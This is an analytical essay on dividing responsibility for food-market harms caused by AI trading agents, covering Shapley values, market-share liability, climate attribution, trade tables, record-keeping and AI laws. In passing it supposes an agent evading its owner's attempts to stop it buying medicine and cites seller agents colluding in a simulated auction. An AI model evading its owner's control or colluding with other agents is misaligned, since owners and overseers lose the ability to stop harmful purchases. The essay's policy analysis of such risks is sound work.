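AI agents make one counterfactual easier to check. If a firm has kept the exact model, instructions and data, an investigator can run the agent again with one input changed, such as the price forecast, and see whether it still withholds the grain. Nobody can do this with a human trader. But the rerun shows only what that agent would have done, and the investigator still has to estimate how the other traders would have responded.

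## Dividing a harm among its contributors

Three firms hold all the grain for sale in a town. Firm A has 5 tonnes, firm B has 3 and firm C has 2. The town runs short if the firms withhold 6 tonnes or more in total, and one week their AI agents withhold all 10. A court that orders the firms to compensate the townspeople needs shares that add up to the whole loss, and degrees of responsibility do not add up in this way. B and C had equal power over the outcome, because each could cause a shortage only together with A. Dividing the loss by the size of the stocks, at 50%, 30% and 20%, would still make B pay more than C.

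### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a total according to each contributor's effect. If the firms withhold their grain one after another, then in each possible order one firm brings the amount withheld to six tonnes and so causes the shortage.

| Order | Tonnes withheld after each firm | Firm that causes the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5, 8, 10 | B |
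| A, C, B | 5, 7, 10 | C |
| B, A, C | 3, 8, 10 | A |
| B, C, A | 3, 5, 10 | A |
| C, A, B | 2, 7, 10 | A |
| C, B, A | 2, 5, 10 | A |

Firm A causes the shortage in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. Their shares, called Shapley values, are therefore 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the harm that would follow if only the contributors in group *S* had acted, contributor *i*'s share is the average over all orders of

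*v*(those before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(those before *i*).

The order in which the firms actually acted does not affect the shares. The two divisions differ only because of the threshold. If there were no threshold and every withheld tonne did the same damage, each firm would add the same amount of harm in every order, and the shares would be 50%, 30% and 20%.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only this method satisfies four rules, each of which has a justification in a damages case:

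- The shares add up to the total, so the victims receive full compensation and no more.
- Two contributors with the same effect in every group pay the same, so a court cannot favour one of them.
- A contributor that never changes the outcome pays nothing. If the shortage had required eight tonnes, C would pay nothing, because its grain would make no difference to any group.
- Dividing two losses separately gives the same result as dividing their sum, so nobody gains by splitting or combining claims.

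*Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* applies the method to companies that fix prices together, whose victims are also harmed through the market. It argues that these rules make the Shapley value the best way to split compensation among cartel members.

*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the Shapley value to harms that would have happened even without any one contributor. The but-for test creates bad incentives in such cases. Suppose two firms can each spend 30 on making their agents safe, and a shortage that costs 100 follows if either fails to. If both fail, neither is a but-for cause, so each may skip the expense in the hope that the other will too. Under the Shapley value, each would pay 50 if both failed, so spending 30 is cheaper.

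The method also works when one harm leads to another. Suppose agents' purchases raise the price of food and leave 400 people short of it. A neighbouring government responds to the higher price by banning exports, which leaves another 600 short. If the buyers are counted first, they add 400 and the ban adds 600. If the ban is counted first, it adds nothing, because the government would not have imposed it without the price rise, and the buyers add all 1,000. Averaging the two orders assigns 700 to the buyers and 300 to the government. The buyers are solely responsible for the first 400 people and share responsibility for the other 600 equally with the government. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* finds that this kind of calculation supports a two-step process in the Restatement, an influential summary of American injury law. A court first separates the parts of a loss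 that have different causes, then divides each part among the people who caused it.

These calculations leave out how badly each contributor behaved. *How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) combines causation with misconduct by giving contributors different weights. A contributor with a larger weight is more likely to come late in the order, when others have already done enough for its action to complete the harm. If A's conduct was twice as bad as that of B and C, its share rises from 67% to 83%, and if it was half as bad, its share falls to 47%. A court would still have to judge the conduct to set the weights.

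The main practical difficulty is that *v* describes markets that never existed, such as one where only A and C withheld grain, so an investigator has to estimate each by simulation. Three firms form eight possible groups, counting the empty one, but ten firms form 1,024. Running each of those groups through 196 simulated seasons, the number the earlier grain district test needed, would take about 200,000 runs. Sampling some of the orders at random reduces the work but adds some error.

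### Who counts as a contributor

The shares also depend on whom the investigator includes. Suppose the agents withheld the grain only because the developer of the model they all run on had updated it. The state kept its grain reserve shut, and the trading platform that carries the firms' orders did nothing, though either could have prevented the shortage. The shortage then required A, at least one of B and C, and all three of these other parties.

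| Contributors counted | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Each other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three firms | 67% | 17% | 17% | – |
| The firms and the developer | 42% | 8% | 8% | 42% |
| The firms, the developer and the state | 30% | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| The firms, the developer, the state and the platform | 23% | 3% | 3% | 23% |

C's share falls from 17% to 3% although it did the same thing in every row. A firm can therefore reduce what it pays by naming more parties. Like the degree of responsibility, the Shapley value is the same for the state as for a stranger with enough grain to feed the town. The court therefore has to limit the list, for example to parties that had a duty to prevent the shortage. It must also decide whether the other parties should cover the share of one that cannot pay or that nobody can sue.

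Dividing one contributor into several also changes the result. If A moved its grain into two subsidiaries, with 3 and 2 tonnes, their combined share of the harm would be 50% instead of 67%. A firm could do the same by spreading its purchases over several agents, so an investigator should group agents by owner. Grouping them by model is open to the objection that it could increase the share of firms that didn't know they were using the same model. If B and C were counted as one contributor for this reason, their combined share would rise from 33% to 50%.

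### Market-share liability

A court sometimes knows that one of many companies injured someone but can't find out which. The Supreme Court of California faced this problem with DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed between 1941 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but only after at least 10 or 12 years. Judith Sindell, one of these daughters, could not identify the maker of the pills her mother had taken. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and pharmacists used whichever brand they had in stock.

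An earlier Californian case offered a partial solution. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that his shot hadn't caused the injury. But both possible culprits were in court, whereas Sindell's appeal involved only five of about 200 companies, and perhaps none of the five had made her mother's pills.

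In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Justice Mosk (1980) wrote for a 4–3 majority that a company's share of DES sales could stand for the chance that it had made the pills Sindell's mother took. Under this rule of market-share liability, the victim must sue the makers of a substantial share of the product. Each company then pays its market share of the damages, unless it proves that it could not have made the product that caused the injury. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

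Under the rule, a company may have to pay for an injury it did not cause, but the errors should balance out over many cases. If 1,000 women suffer equal injuries and a company made 20% of the pills, it probably injured about 200 of them. Paying 20% of each woman's damages costs the company the same as paying those 200 women in full.

The three dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even when it had probably played no part in the victim's injury. They also complained that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share, and that companies within reach of California courts might have to pay for those that were not. The court later addressed part of this criticism by narrowing the rule. In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), Mosk wrote that 10% of national sales was not substantial. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), he wrote that each company owed only its own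 share, even if the victim then received less than her full loss.

Courts have also been reluctant to apply the rule to products that vary. Pennsylvania's supreme court refused in 1997 to apply it to lead paint, partly because the paints differed in how much lead a child's body would absorb. A company's market share is a poor guide to the harm it caused if its product was safer than the others.

Market-share liability best fits harms from AI agents when, as with DES, one unknown party caused the whole injury. Suppose a family loses its ration after one of several identical agents rejects its application, and no record shows which firm was running the agent. The rule fits the grain shortage less well, because the firms that withheld grain are known and no single firm caused a particular household's hunger. In that case, market share measures a firm's size but not the chance that it was responsible.

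The companies in the DES case had also allegedly sold a drug they should have known was dangerous, whereas storing grain is often lawful and useful. Charging every trader by its share of the stored grain would penalise those who had prepared sensibly for a bad harvest.

### From one company's emissions to economic losses

Climate scientists have developed the most complete method for tracing a diffuse harm to one contributor. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimates how much income the world lost between 1991 and 2020 from extreme heat caused by individual fossil fuel companies. For each company, it compares the real world with a simulated one that lacks only that company's emissions. This leave-one-out comparison has three steps.

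The first step is to estimate how much Chevron's emissions raised the global temperature. Between 1920 and 2020, those emissions contained 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon, including the carbon released when customers burned its fuel. The researchers ran a simple climate model 1,001 times with all human emissions and 1,001 times without Chevron's, varying uncertain features such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. On average, Chevron accounted for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020.

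The second step estimates local heat from global temperature. The researchers used 80 simulations from more detailed climate models to estimate how much hotter each region's five hottest days of the year become for each degree of global warming. In a hypothetical region where those days warm by 1.2°C per degree, Chevron's 0.025°C contribution to global warming would make them 1.2 × 0.025 = 0.03°C hotter.

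The third step converts heat into lost income. Callahan and Mankin used regional records from 1979 to 2016 to estimate how economic growth changed in years with hotter extremes. In tropical regions, growth falls by more than one percentage point for each extra degree on the five hottest days, while the effects in temperate regions are modest. If the invented region loses exactly one point per degree and has an economy of $100 billion, Chevron's 0.03°C costs it about $30 million that year. Callahan and Mankin assume growth later rebounds, because past economies recovered within two or three years of a heatwave.

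Across all regions and years, the loss attributed to Chevron is $1.98 trillion (90% range $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion). The loss attributed to all 111 companies in the study is $28 trillion (range $12 trillion to $49 trillion). Estimates for single events are less certain. For the Russian heatwave of 2010, Chevron's estimated economic effect ranges from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

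Total losses rise almost linearly with emissions, by about $834 billion for each percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850. Removing one company at a time therefore gives losses that roughly add up to the whole, as Shapley values would. This leave-one-out method fails for the grain firms. There would be no shortage without A's five tonnes, but there would still be one without B's or C's grain, so the method would assign 100% to A and nothing to the others.

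The size of a company's share still depends on choices that can't be made scientifically. For a company responsible for 5% of global emissions, the loss is $4.2 trillion if the count starts in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first successful forecast of global warming, and $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990. The count also assigns producers the emissions from fuel their customers burned, which another analyst could assign to drivers or power stations.

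A more basic objection is that if Chevron had never sold oil, other companies might have sold more, and the warming might have been almost the same. Callahan and Mankin hold the oil trade constant rather than predict how it would have changed. They note that their comparison also fits a world in which Chevron sold the same fuel but prevented or removed the emissions. Their estimates therefore show what the emissions did, but not whether the world would have been cooler without the company. The estimates also leave out the benefits of the energy.

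Losses in dollars are a poor measure of hunger. An analyst applying the method to a grain shortage would need to replace the third step with an estimate of how many people a price rise pushes below the subsistence floor.

Another method estimates how much emissions raised the chance of an event. A 2026 study by Callahan found that the ten highest-emitting private fossil fuel producers made the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest 31% more likely, according to AGU's *Here's how much major emitters have raised the risk of extreme weather* (2026). Those companies' share of the risk is 1 − 1/1.31, or about 24%. The share would reach 50% only if they had doubled the risk, so a court that asks whether the companies more likely than not caused the heatwave would probably answer no. A court that accepts proportional liability could hold them liable for 24% of the damage.

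By May 2025, no court had awarded damages on this basis, and only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded at all (Insurance Journal, 2025). CleanTechnica's *Science, Attribution Studies, & Identifying Climate Criminals* (2026) quotes the lawyer Michael Buschbacher, who doubts that anyone can link one company's emissions to a particular injury closely enough to satisfy the law. In October 2026, the US Supreme Court heard a case between the oil company Suncor and officials in Boulder, Colorado. The ruling could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (Ford, 2026) reported that the outcome looked open after the hearing.

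Legislators can avoid some of these disputes by writing into law how to calculate each contributor's share. A Vermont act requires fossil fuel companies to pay for climate damage. *Dartmouth Mankin RFI Response* advised the state to divide each company's emissions by total fossil fuel emissions between 1995 and 2024. A similar law for food markets could base the shares on stocks or purchases, but lawmakers would first have to decide which purchases to penalise.

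### Why markets respond differently from the atmosphere

Markets have no equivalent of the link from emissions to temperature. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same amount of warming whoever emits it, and news about an emitter such as Chevron does not change that amount. In a grain market, one buyer's effect depends on what the others do, and they change their plans when the price changes.

Suppose a district's grain supply is 60 tonnes a day, and one trader's agent puts 3 of those tonnes into storage. That is 5% of the supply, so with an elasticity of demand of 0.5, the rough formula for price effects gives a price rise of 5% / 0.5 = 10%. A leave-one-out comparison that held everyone else's purchases fixed would attribute the full 10% to the agent. But if other traders would have stored two of the three tonnes in the agent's absence, the agent adds only one tonne to storage and raises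 the price by about 3%. If its purchases instead alarmed other traders into storing more grain, its true effect would be more than 10%.

An investigator can estimate these reactions, but they are less stable than the physics. A model fitted to ordinary months would have got even the direction of American rice shoppers' reaction wrong in the spring of 2008. Market investigators should therefore report two figures, one that holds the other traders' purchases constant and one that includes their likely reactions.

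### Tracing harm through trade tables

Governments publish input–output tables, which record how much each sector of the economy buys from the others. Researchers use these tables to link harm at one end of a supply chain to customers at the other. The table below gives invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, for a country with only two sectors. Customers at home buy electricity, and customers abroad buy factory goods.

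| Seller | Sold to power stations | Sold to factories | Sold to final customers | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 0 | 60 | 190 (at home) | 250 |
| Factories | 25 | 0 | 95 (abroad) | 120 |

Factories use 60/120 = 0.5 dollars of electricity for each dollar of goods they produce, and power stations use 25/250 = 0.1 dollars of goods for each dollar of electricity. To fill the foreign orders alone, factory output *F* and power output *P* must satisfy

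*F* = 95 + 0.1*P* and *P* = 0.5*F*,

which gives *F* = 100 and *P* = 50. With many sectors, the same calculation is

*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*,

where *y* lists what final customers buy, *A* lists the inputs per dollar of output, *I* is the identity matrix, and *x* is the output each sector must produce.

Suppose power stations emit 4 tonnes of soot for each million dollars of output and factories emit 1 tonne. The foreign orders then account for 4 × 50 + 1 × 100 = 300 of the 1,120 tonnes emitted nationally. If the soot kills 112 people a year and every tonne is equally deadly, the table links 30 of the deaths to customers abroad. Two-thirds of the soot from their orders comes from power stations, which sell nothing directly to those customers.

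Analysts can also split the total among the paths through the supply chain. *Critical supply chains for mitigating PM2.5 emission-related mortalities in India* calls this structural path analysis. In the example, 95 tonnes come from the factories that fill the foreign orders and 190 from the power stations that supply those factories. The longer paths together add only 15 tonnes, so the electricity supply is the best place to reduce the harm.

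Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Transboundary health impacts of transported global air pollution and international trade*, applied this approach to deaths in 2007 from fine-particle air pollution. They estimated the pollution emitted in each of 13 world regions and used trade tables to link it to the regions where people consumed the goods. They then simulated how the pollution spread and calculated the deaths from four diseases. Of 3.45 million deaths, they associated 762,400, or 22% (95% range 19% to 26%), with goods and services produced in one region and consumed in another.

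Consumption in western Europe and the United States was linked to more than 108,600 deaths in China, while pollution that blew over from China was linked to only about 3,100 deaths in those two regions. An analysis that tracked only windborne pollution would have missed most of the connection between Western consumption and deaths from air pollution. *Consumption in the G20 nations causes particulate air pollution* later linked 1.98 million deaths in 2010 to consumption in 19 large economies, but that figure includes deaths within the consuming countries.

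These links do not show how many people would have lived if Western customers had bought nothing. In the two-sector example, factories that lost their foreign customers might find new buyers for 80% of the goods. Soot would then fall by 60 tonnes instead of 300, preventing 6 deaths instead of 30. The table cannot predict this because it records last year's purchases and assumes that each sector always uses the same inputs. Production might also move to a country with cleaner or dirtier power stations.

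*Trade-driven relocation of air pollution and health impacts in China* illustrates how trade can be linked to deaths and still reduce the total number of deaths. It attributes 208,500 deaths in 2007 to China's exports, but estimates that trade between Chinese provinces avoided 78,500 deaths overall, even though it made pollution worse in poorer inland provinces. Tracing each sale between provinces would still have linked this trade to deaths, because every factory that made the goods emitted some pollution. Whether the trade saved lives depends on where people would otherwise have made the goods.

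Trade tables could show which foreign customers bought the flour and meat produced with a hungry region's grain. But the tables combine thousands of firms into one sector and usually cover a whole year, so an investigator would need records of individual transactions to identify the part AI agents played. The tables also miss harm caused when purchases stop. If flour mills' agents switch from smallholders to large farms, the smallholders' lost sales do not appear in a table of what the mills bought.

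### What each method can answer

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | How should contributors share the whole harm, given their effects? | The harm that each possible group would have caused | The list includes the right contributors |
| Market-share liability | Who should pay when nobody knows which firm caused an injury? | Each firm's sales in the relevant market | Every firm's product carries the same risk |
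| Leave-one-out attribution | How much smaller would the harm be without one contributor's input? | Each contributor's input, and a model that links it to the harm | Other contributors do not react, unless the model includes their reactions |
| Trade-table tracing | Which customers are at the other end of the supply chain? | Sales between sectors, and the harm per unit of output | A sector uses the same inputs whichever customer it serves |

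For the three grain firms, dividing the harm by stocks assigns 50% to A, 30% to B and 20% to C. The Shapley value assigns 67%, 17% and 17%, and the leave-one-out method assigns all of it to A. All three divisions are valid. A regulator that can restrain only one firm should use the leave-one-out result, because A is the only firm that could have prevented the shortage on its own. A court dividing damages among all three has better reason to use the Shapley value, since B and C could also have prevented the shortage by acting together.

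## Records, thresholds and the rules in force

An investigator dividing responsibility for a grain shortage among three firms has to know how much grain each firm held and what its agents did with it. Outsiders rarely have records of this. Even with good records, someone has to decide how much evidence justifies restricting the agents, and the laws written for advanced AI are of little help with harm that arises through markets.

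### Who holds the records

| Record | What a tester uses it for | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, good, quantity and price of each order | Linking purchases to price changes | The trading firm, and the exchange or platform if the firm used one |
| Whether an agent or a person placed the order | Measuring the agents' share of trade | The trading firm, if it labels its orders |
| The agent's model and version | Finding agents that may make the same mistakes | The model's developer and the software supplier |
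| Stocks and deliveries | Telling storage from ordinary use | The trading firm, warehouses and carriers |
| The agent's instructions, input data and stated reasons | Rerunning a decision | The trading firm or its software supplier, if either keeps them |

None of these companies can detect the harm alone. A developer may receive requests from hundreds of traders' agents without knowing how much grain is in the warehouses, while a warehouse operator knows the stock but not which model ordered it.

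Stock records also provide a check on the other records, because

closing stock = opening stock + purchases − sales − losses.

In the grain district, agents that store nine tonnes a day should add 270 tonnes to stocks in 30 days. If the warehouses report an increase of 230 tonnes, the other 40 tonnes have spoiled, left the district or gone somewhere that does not report its stocks. The agents' stated reasons are weaker evidence because a language model's explanation can leave out what caused its decision. The input data are more useful because an investigator needs them to rerun the decision.

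New standards for agents record only part of this. Aldridge describes x402, a payment standard that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025. A seller's server replies to an agent's request with payment terms. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token that usually tracks a currency such as the dollar. An intermediary then settles the payment on a blockchain, a shared ledger. The agent needs no account with the seller. The ledger shows that one wallet paid another, but it doesn't necessarily show who owns the wallets or whether the buyer stored the goods.

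The draft identity standard ERC-8004 adds three registries: one of agents, one of feedback from their clients, and one of outside checks on their work. As Aldridge describes them, neither these two standards nor the Model Context Protocol requires a record of an agent's underlying model or its owner's stocks. A firm could also register many agents, so a regulator would need the legal owner's name to group them. A grain trader who pays by bank transfer may leave no trace in any of these systems.

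The EU has gone further in specifying what AI developers should record. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. After a serious incident, signatories must document the model involved, the people affected and the chain of events that "directly or indirectly" led to it, and keep the documents for at least five years. But a developer has to report an incident only after learning that its model was involved. In a market, an investigator may need the records to discover that the model was involved.

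### Sharing records without helping firms collude

Traders have good reason to keep their orders secret. If rivals learn that a miller must buy 50 tonnes by Friday, they can buy first and charge the miller more. Aldridge describes a similar problem on blockchains, where those who decide the order of transactions can profit from seeing other people's trades before they go through.

Shared records could also make collusion easier. In Bichler and colleagues' pricing experiments, hiding a rival's price was one of the changes that lowered prices most. Aldridge cites a simulated auction in which seller agents colluded more when they could communicate directly. A public feed of every firm's stocks could have a similar effect by showing each firm whether its rivals were still holding back grain. The proposed settlement over rent-setting software would limit the software's training to data at least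 a year old, which would be too old to use for detecting hunger.

A regulator can avoid this trade-off by collecting records promptly but publishing them later. Firms would report their orders and stocks in confidence every week, and the regulator would publish only totals. Even a total can reveal a rival's stock. If two firms hold a total of eight tonnes, the one with five knows that the other has three. The regulator should therefore withhold totals that cover only a few firms or come mostly from one.

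Published totals might have helped in Bangladesh in 1974, when traders overestimated price rises and nobody had reliable figures for grain stocks. But a very low total could start a panic, so before publishing one, the regulator should plan how to release or import grain.

Reporting costs money, so a regulator may want to exempt small firms. But a hundred small shops could move the price together if their agents run on the same model. The company that supplies the agents could report the shops' combined orders instead, which would also spare the shops the paperwork.

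### Setting a threshold in advance

If a developer chooses the threshold after seeing the results, it can choose one that its agents pass. The tester and the regulator should therefore agree beforehand on the measure, the size of effect that matters, how sure they need to be, and what will happen at each level. The table gives an invented rule for the grain district. The rule counts the people whom the agents push below the subsistence floor of 400 g a day, compared with a feasible better-behaved agent.

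| People pushed below the floor | Chance required that the true number is at least this high | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | Closer study of orders, stocks and households |
| 2,000 | 50% | A limit on how much grain the agents may store |
| 5,000 | 80% | Suspension of the agents' purchases |

Suppose monitoring produces an estimate of 3,000 people with a standard error of 2,000. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve around the estimate, there is an 89% chance that the true number is at least 500, a 69% chance that it is at least 2,000, and a 16% chance that it is at least 5,000. The regulator would study the market and limit storage, but would not suspend the agents. The estimate would not be statistically significant in a conventional test, because its 95% interval, about −900 to 6,900, includes zero.

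The required chance should depend on the cost of each kind of error. Let *F* be the cost of acting against harmless agents and *M* the cost of failing to act against harmful ones. Acting has the lower expected cost if the chance that the agents are harmful is greater than

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

The 50% threshold in the table therefore implies that a needless limit costs as much as a missed harm. If a needless limit costs 2 million rupees and a missed harm costs 18 million, the regulator should act once it is 10% sure of harm. A regulator that waits until it is 95% sure treats a needless limit as 19 times as costly as a missed harm.

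Suspension needs stronger evidence because it can also cause hunger. In the earlier example, the district's grain supply might fall in the second half of the season. If each half lasts 90 days, agents that store nine tonnes a day leave the 40,000 labourers each 25 g a day below the floor in the first half, a total shortfall of 90 tonnes. Suspending the agents prevents this shortfall. But if nobody else stores grain and the later supply is poor, the labourers will each be 100 g a day below the floor in the second half, a total shortfall of 360 tonnes. Suspension therefore reduces the expected shortfall only if the chance of a poor supply is below 90/360, or 25%.

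Limiting the agents to six tonnes a day would avoid both shortfalls. Suspension could also backfire if human traders took over and stored more than the agents had.

The rule should set a deadline for action and name the official who must meet it, since in Bengal the price of rice passed the official warning level but the government never declared a famine. It should also specify when the regulator will lift the restrictions, because a limit that protects labourers in one season could prevent useful storage in the next.

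### What the laws of California and New York cover

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) covers catastrophic risks from frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, through a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

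- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The governor signed its final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

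A shortage of food or medicine could easily kill more than 50 people, but the other conditions exclude most harm through markets. An agent that buys grain at the market price commits none of the listed crimes. A shortage that builds up over weeks, through thousands of orders from different firms, is also hard to call a single incident. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 academic works and concluded that systemic risks from AI rarely have one source and tend to build up gradually. A definition based on single incidents fits such risks poorly, though the review did not assess how plausible they are.

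The table applies the definitions to three hypothetical cases in which more than 50 people die. The last column anticipates the EU's rules.

| Case | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents lawfully store grain during a shortage | Almost certainly outside | Possibly inside, if the developer identifies the risk |
| An unsupervised agent sells fake medicine | Probably inside, as theft by false pretence | Possibly inside, as a risk to public health |
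| An agent evades its owner's attempts to stop it buying up medicine | Probably inside, as evading control | Probably inside, as loss of control |

Even if a case met the American definitions, the duties would fall mainly on the model's developer, not on the trader who uses it. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and New York requires reports within 72 hours. Both states exempt these reports from public records laws and will publish anonymised summaries, so an outside tester will learn little about any one incident.

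The California definition may also be slow to change. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and developers each year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The office that administers New York's law can recommend changes to any part of it in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

### Systemic risk in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Harm to public health or to society as a whole can qualify. The definition does not list crimes or require the harm to come from a single incident.

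Two parts of this definition could still exclude the grain agents. Human traders and simple software also hoard, so a developer could argue that hoarding is not specific to advanced models. The definition also requires an impact on the EU market, so it is doubtful that hunger confined to a district outside the EU would count.

The code of practice requires signatories to assess four risks for every model it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of these concerns the price or supply of essential goods. But signatories must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include risks to economic security and critical sectors. Its list of possible sources of risk includes models "colluding" with other AI systems, models failing to coordinate with them, and the number of businesses that use a model, which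 matters if their agents all make the same mistake.

A developer that signs the code therefore has good reason to consider harm through markets, but has considerable discretion over whether to include it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Under European Commission guidance, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when officials designate it as posing systemic risk, so an agent's ability to place orders could help bring its model under these rules.

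### Developers' own frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern similar dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, which is close to the scale in the state laws. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment.

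Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, a term broad enough to include a famine. The policy provides for risk reports and external review, so the company could publish the results of a market simulation in a risk report.

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared five developers' frameworks in November 2025, and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. A tester should check the version in force when the developer released the model.

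### The Swedish analysis

*Collective Societal Risks* (April 2026), from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that risks that build up from many lawful actions "largely fall between established legal categories" in EU law. EU rules mostly address defective products, illegal content and harm to identifiable people. Millions of AI recommendations that push people in the same direction may do harm even if no single one does. Different authorities supervise products and online services, and none is responsible for the combined effect on society.

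The analysis compares this gap with the history of chemical regulation. Early European laws covered specific substances and hazards and proved inadequate when people were exposed to many chemicals at once. Later rules addressed the combined risks.

The agency mainly examines how AI influences people's beliefs and choices, not whether they can afford food. It acknowledges that evidence of effects on trade is limited and does not try to measure these effects. Its legal argument applies to purchasing agents by analogy, but it provides no evidence that such agents have caused shortages.

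The gap is also narrower for some kinds of access. The agency notes that the AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that assess creditworthiness or help public authorities make decisions. An agent that refuses someone a loan or a benefit is therefore more likely to face specific rules than one that buys grain.

### The case for using existing law

The agency does not propose new legislation, and there is a good case for leaving harm through markets to existing institutions. Competition authorities can act against cartels and abuses of dominance, and according to the Swedish analysis they already consider the combined effect of small practices. Consumer law covers deceptive sellers. Governments can regulate commodity markets, as India has done by limiting how much wheat traders may hold. Relief programmes can feed people without proof of who caused the shortage.

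These institutions also know more about food markets than an AI developer does. The RAISE Act leaves duties under other laws in place, so its narrow definition of catastrophic risk does not excuse anyone from them. Widening that definition to include ordinary price effects could require developers to assess huge numbers of lawful purchases and distract them from dangers such as weapons.

The existing rules also have gaps. Competition law usually requires an agreement or a dominant firm, and there may be neither when the agents of ten small traders respond separately to the same forecast. Consumer law mainly protects customers, but the labourers who go hungry may never have bought anything from those traders. Relief can arrive late, and it does not stop the agents from buying more.

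Limits on stocks come closest to solving the problem because they apply whether or not firms collude and whether a person or an agent placed the order. A limit on each firm can still fail if many small firms buy at once, so the regulator also needs to track the total.

Food and commodity regulators therefore seem better placed to act than AI regulators, but they need to know which purchases come from agents that share a model. None of the AI rules described above requires developers to tell them. Lawmakers could require developers and software suppliers to report their agents' combined purchases of essential goods, without changing the definition of catastrophic risk.
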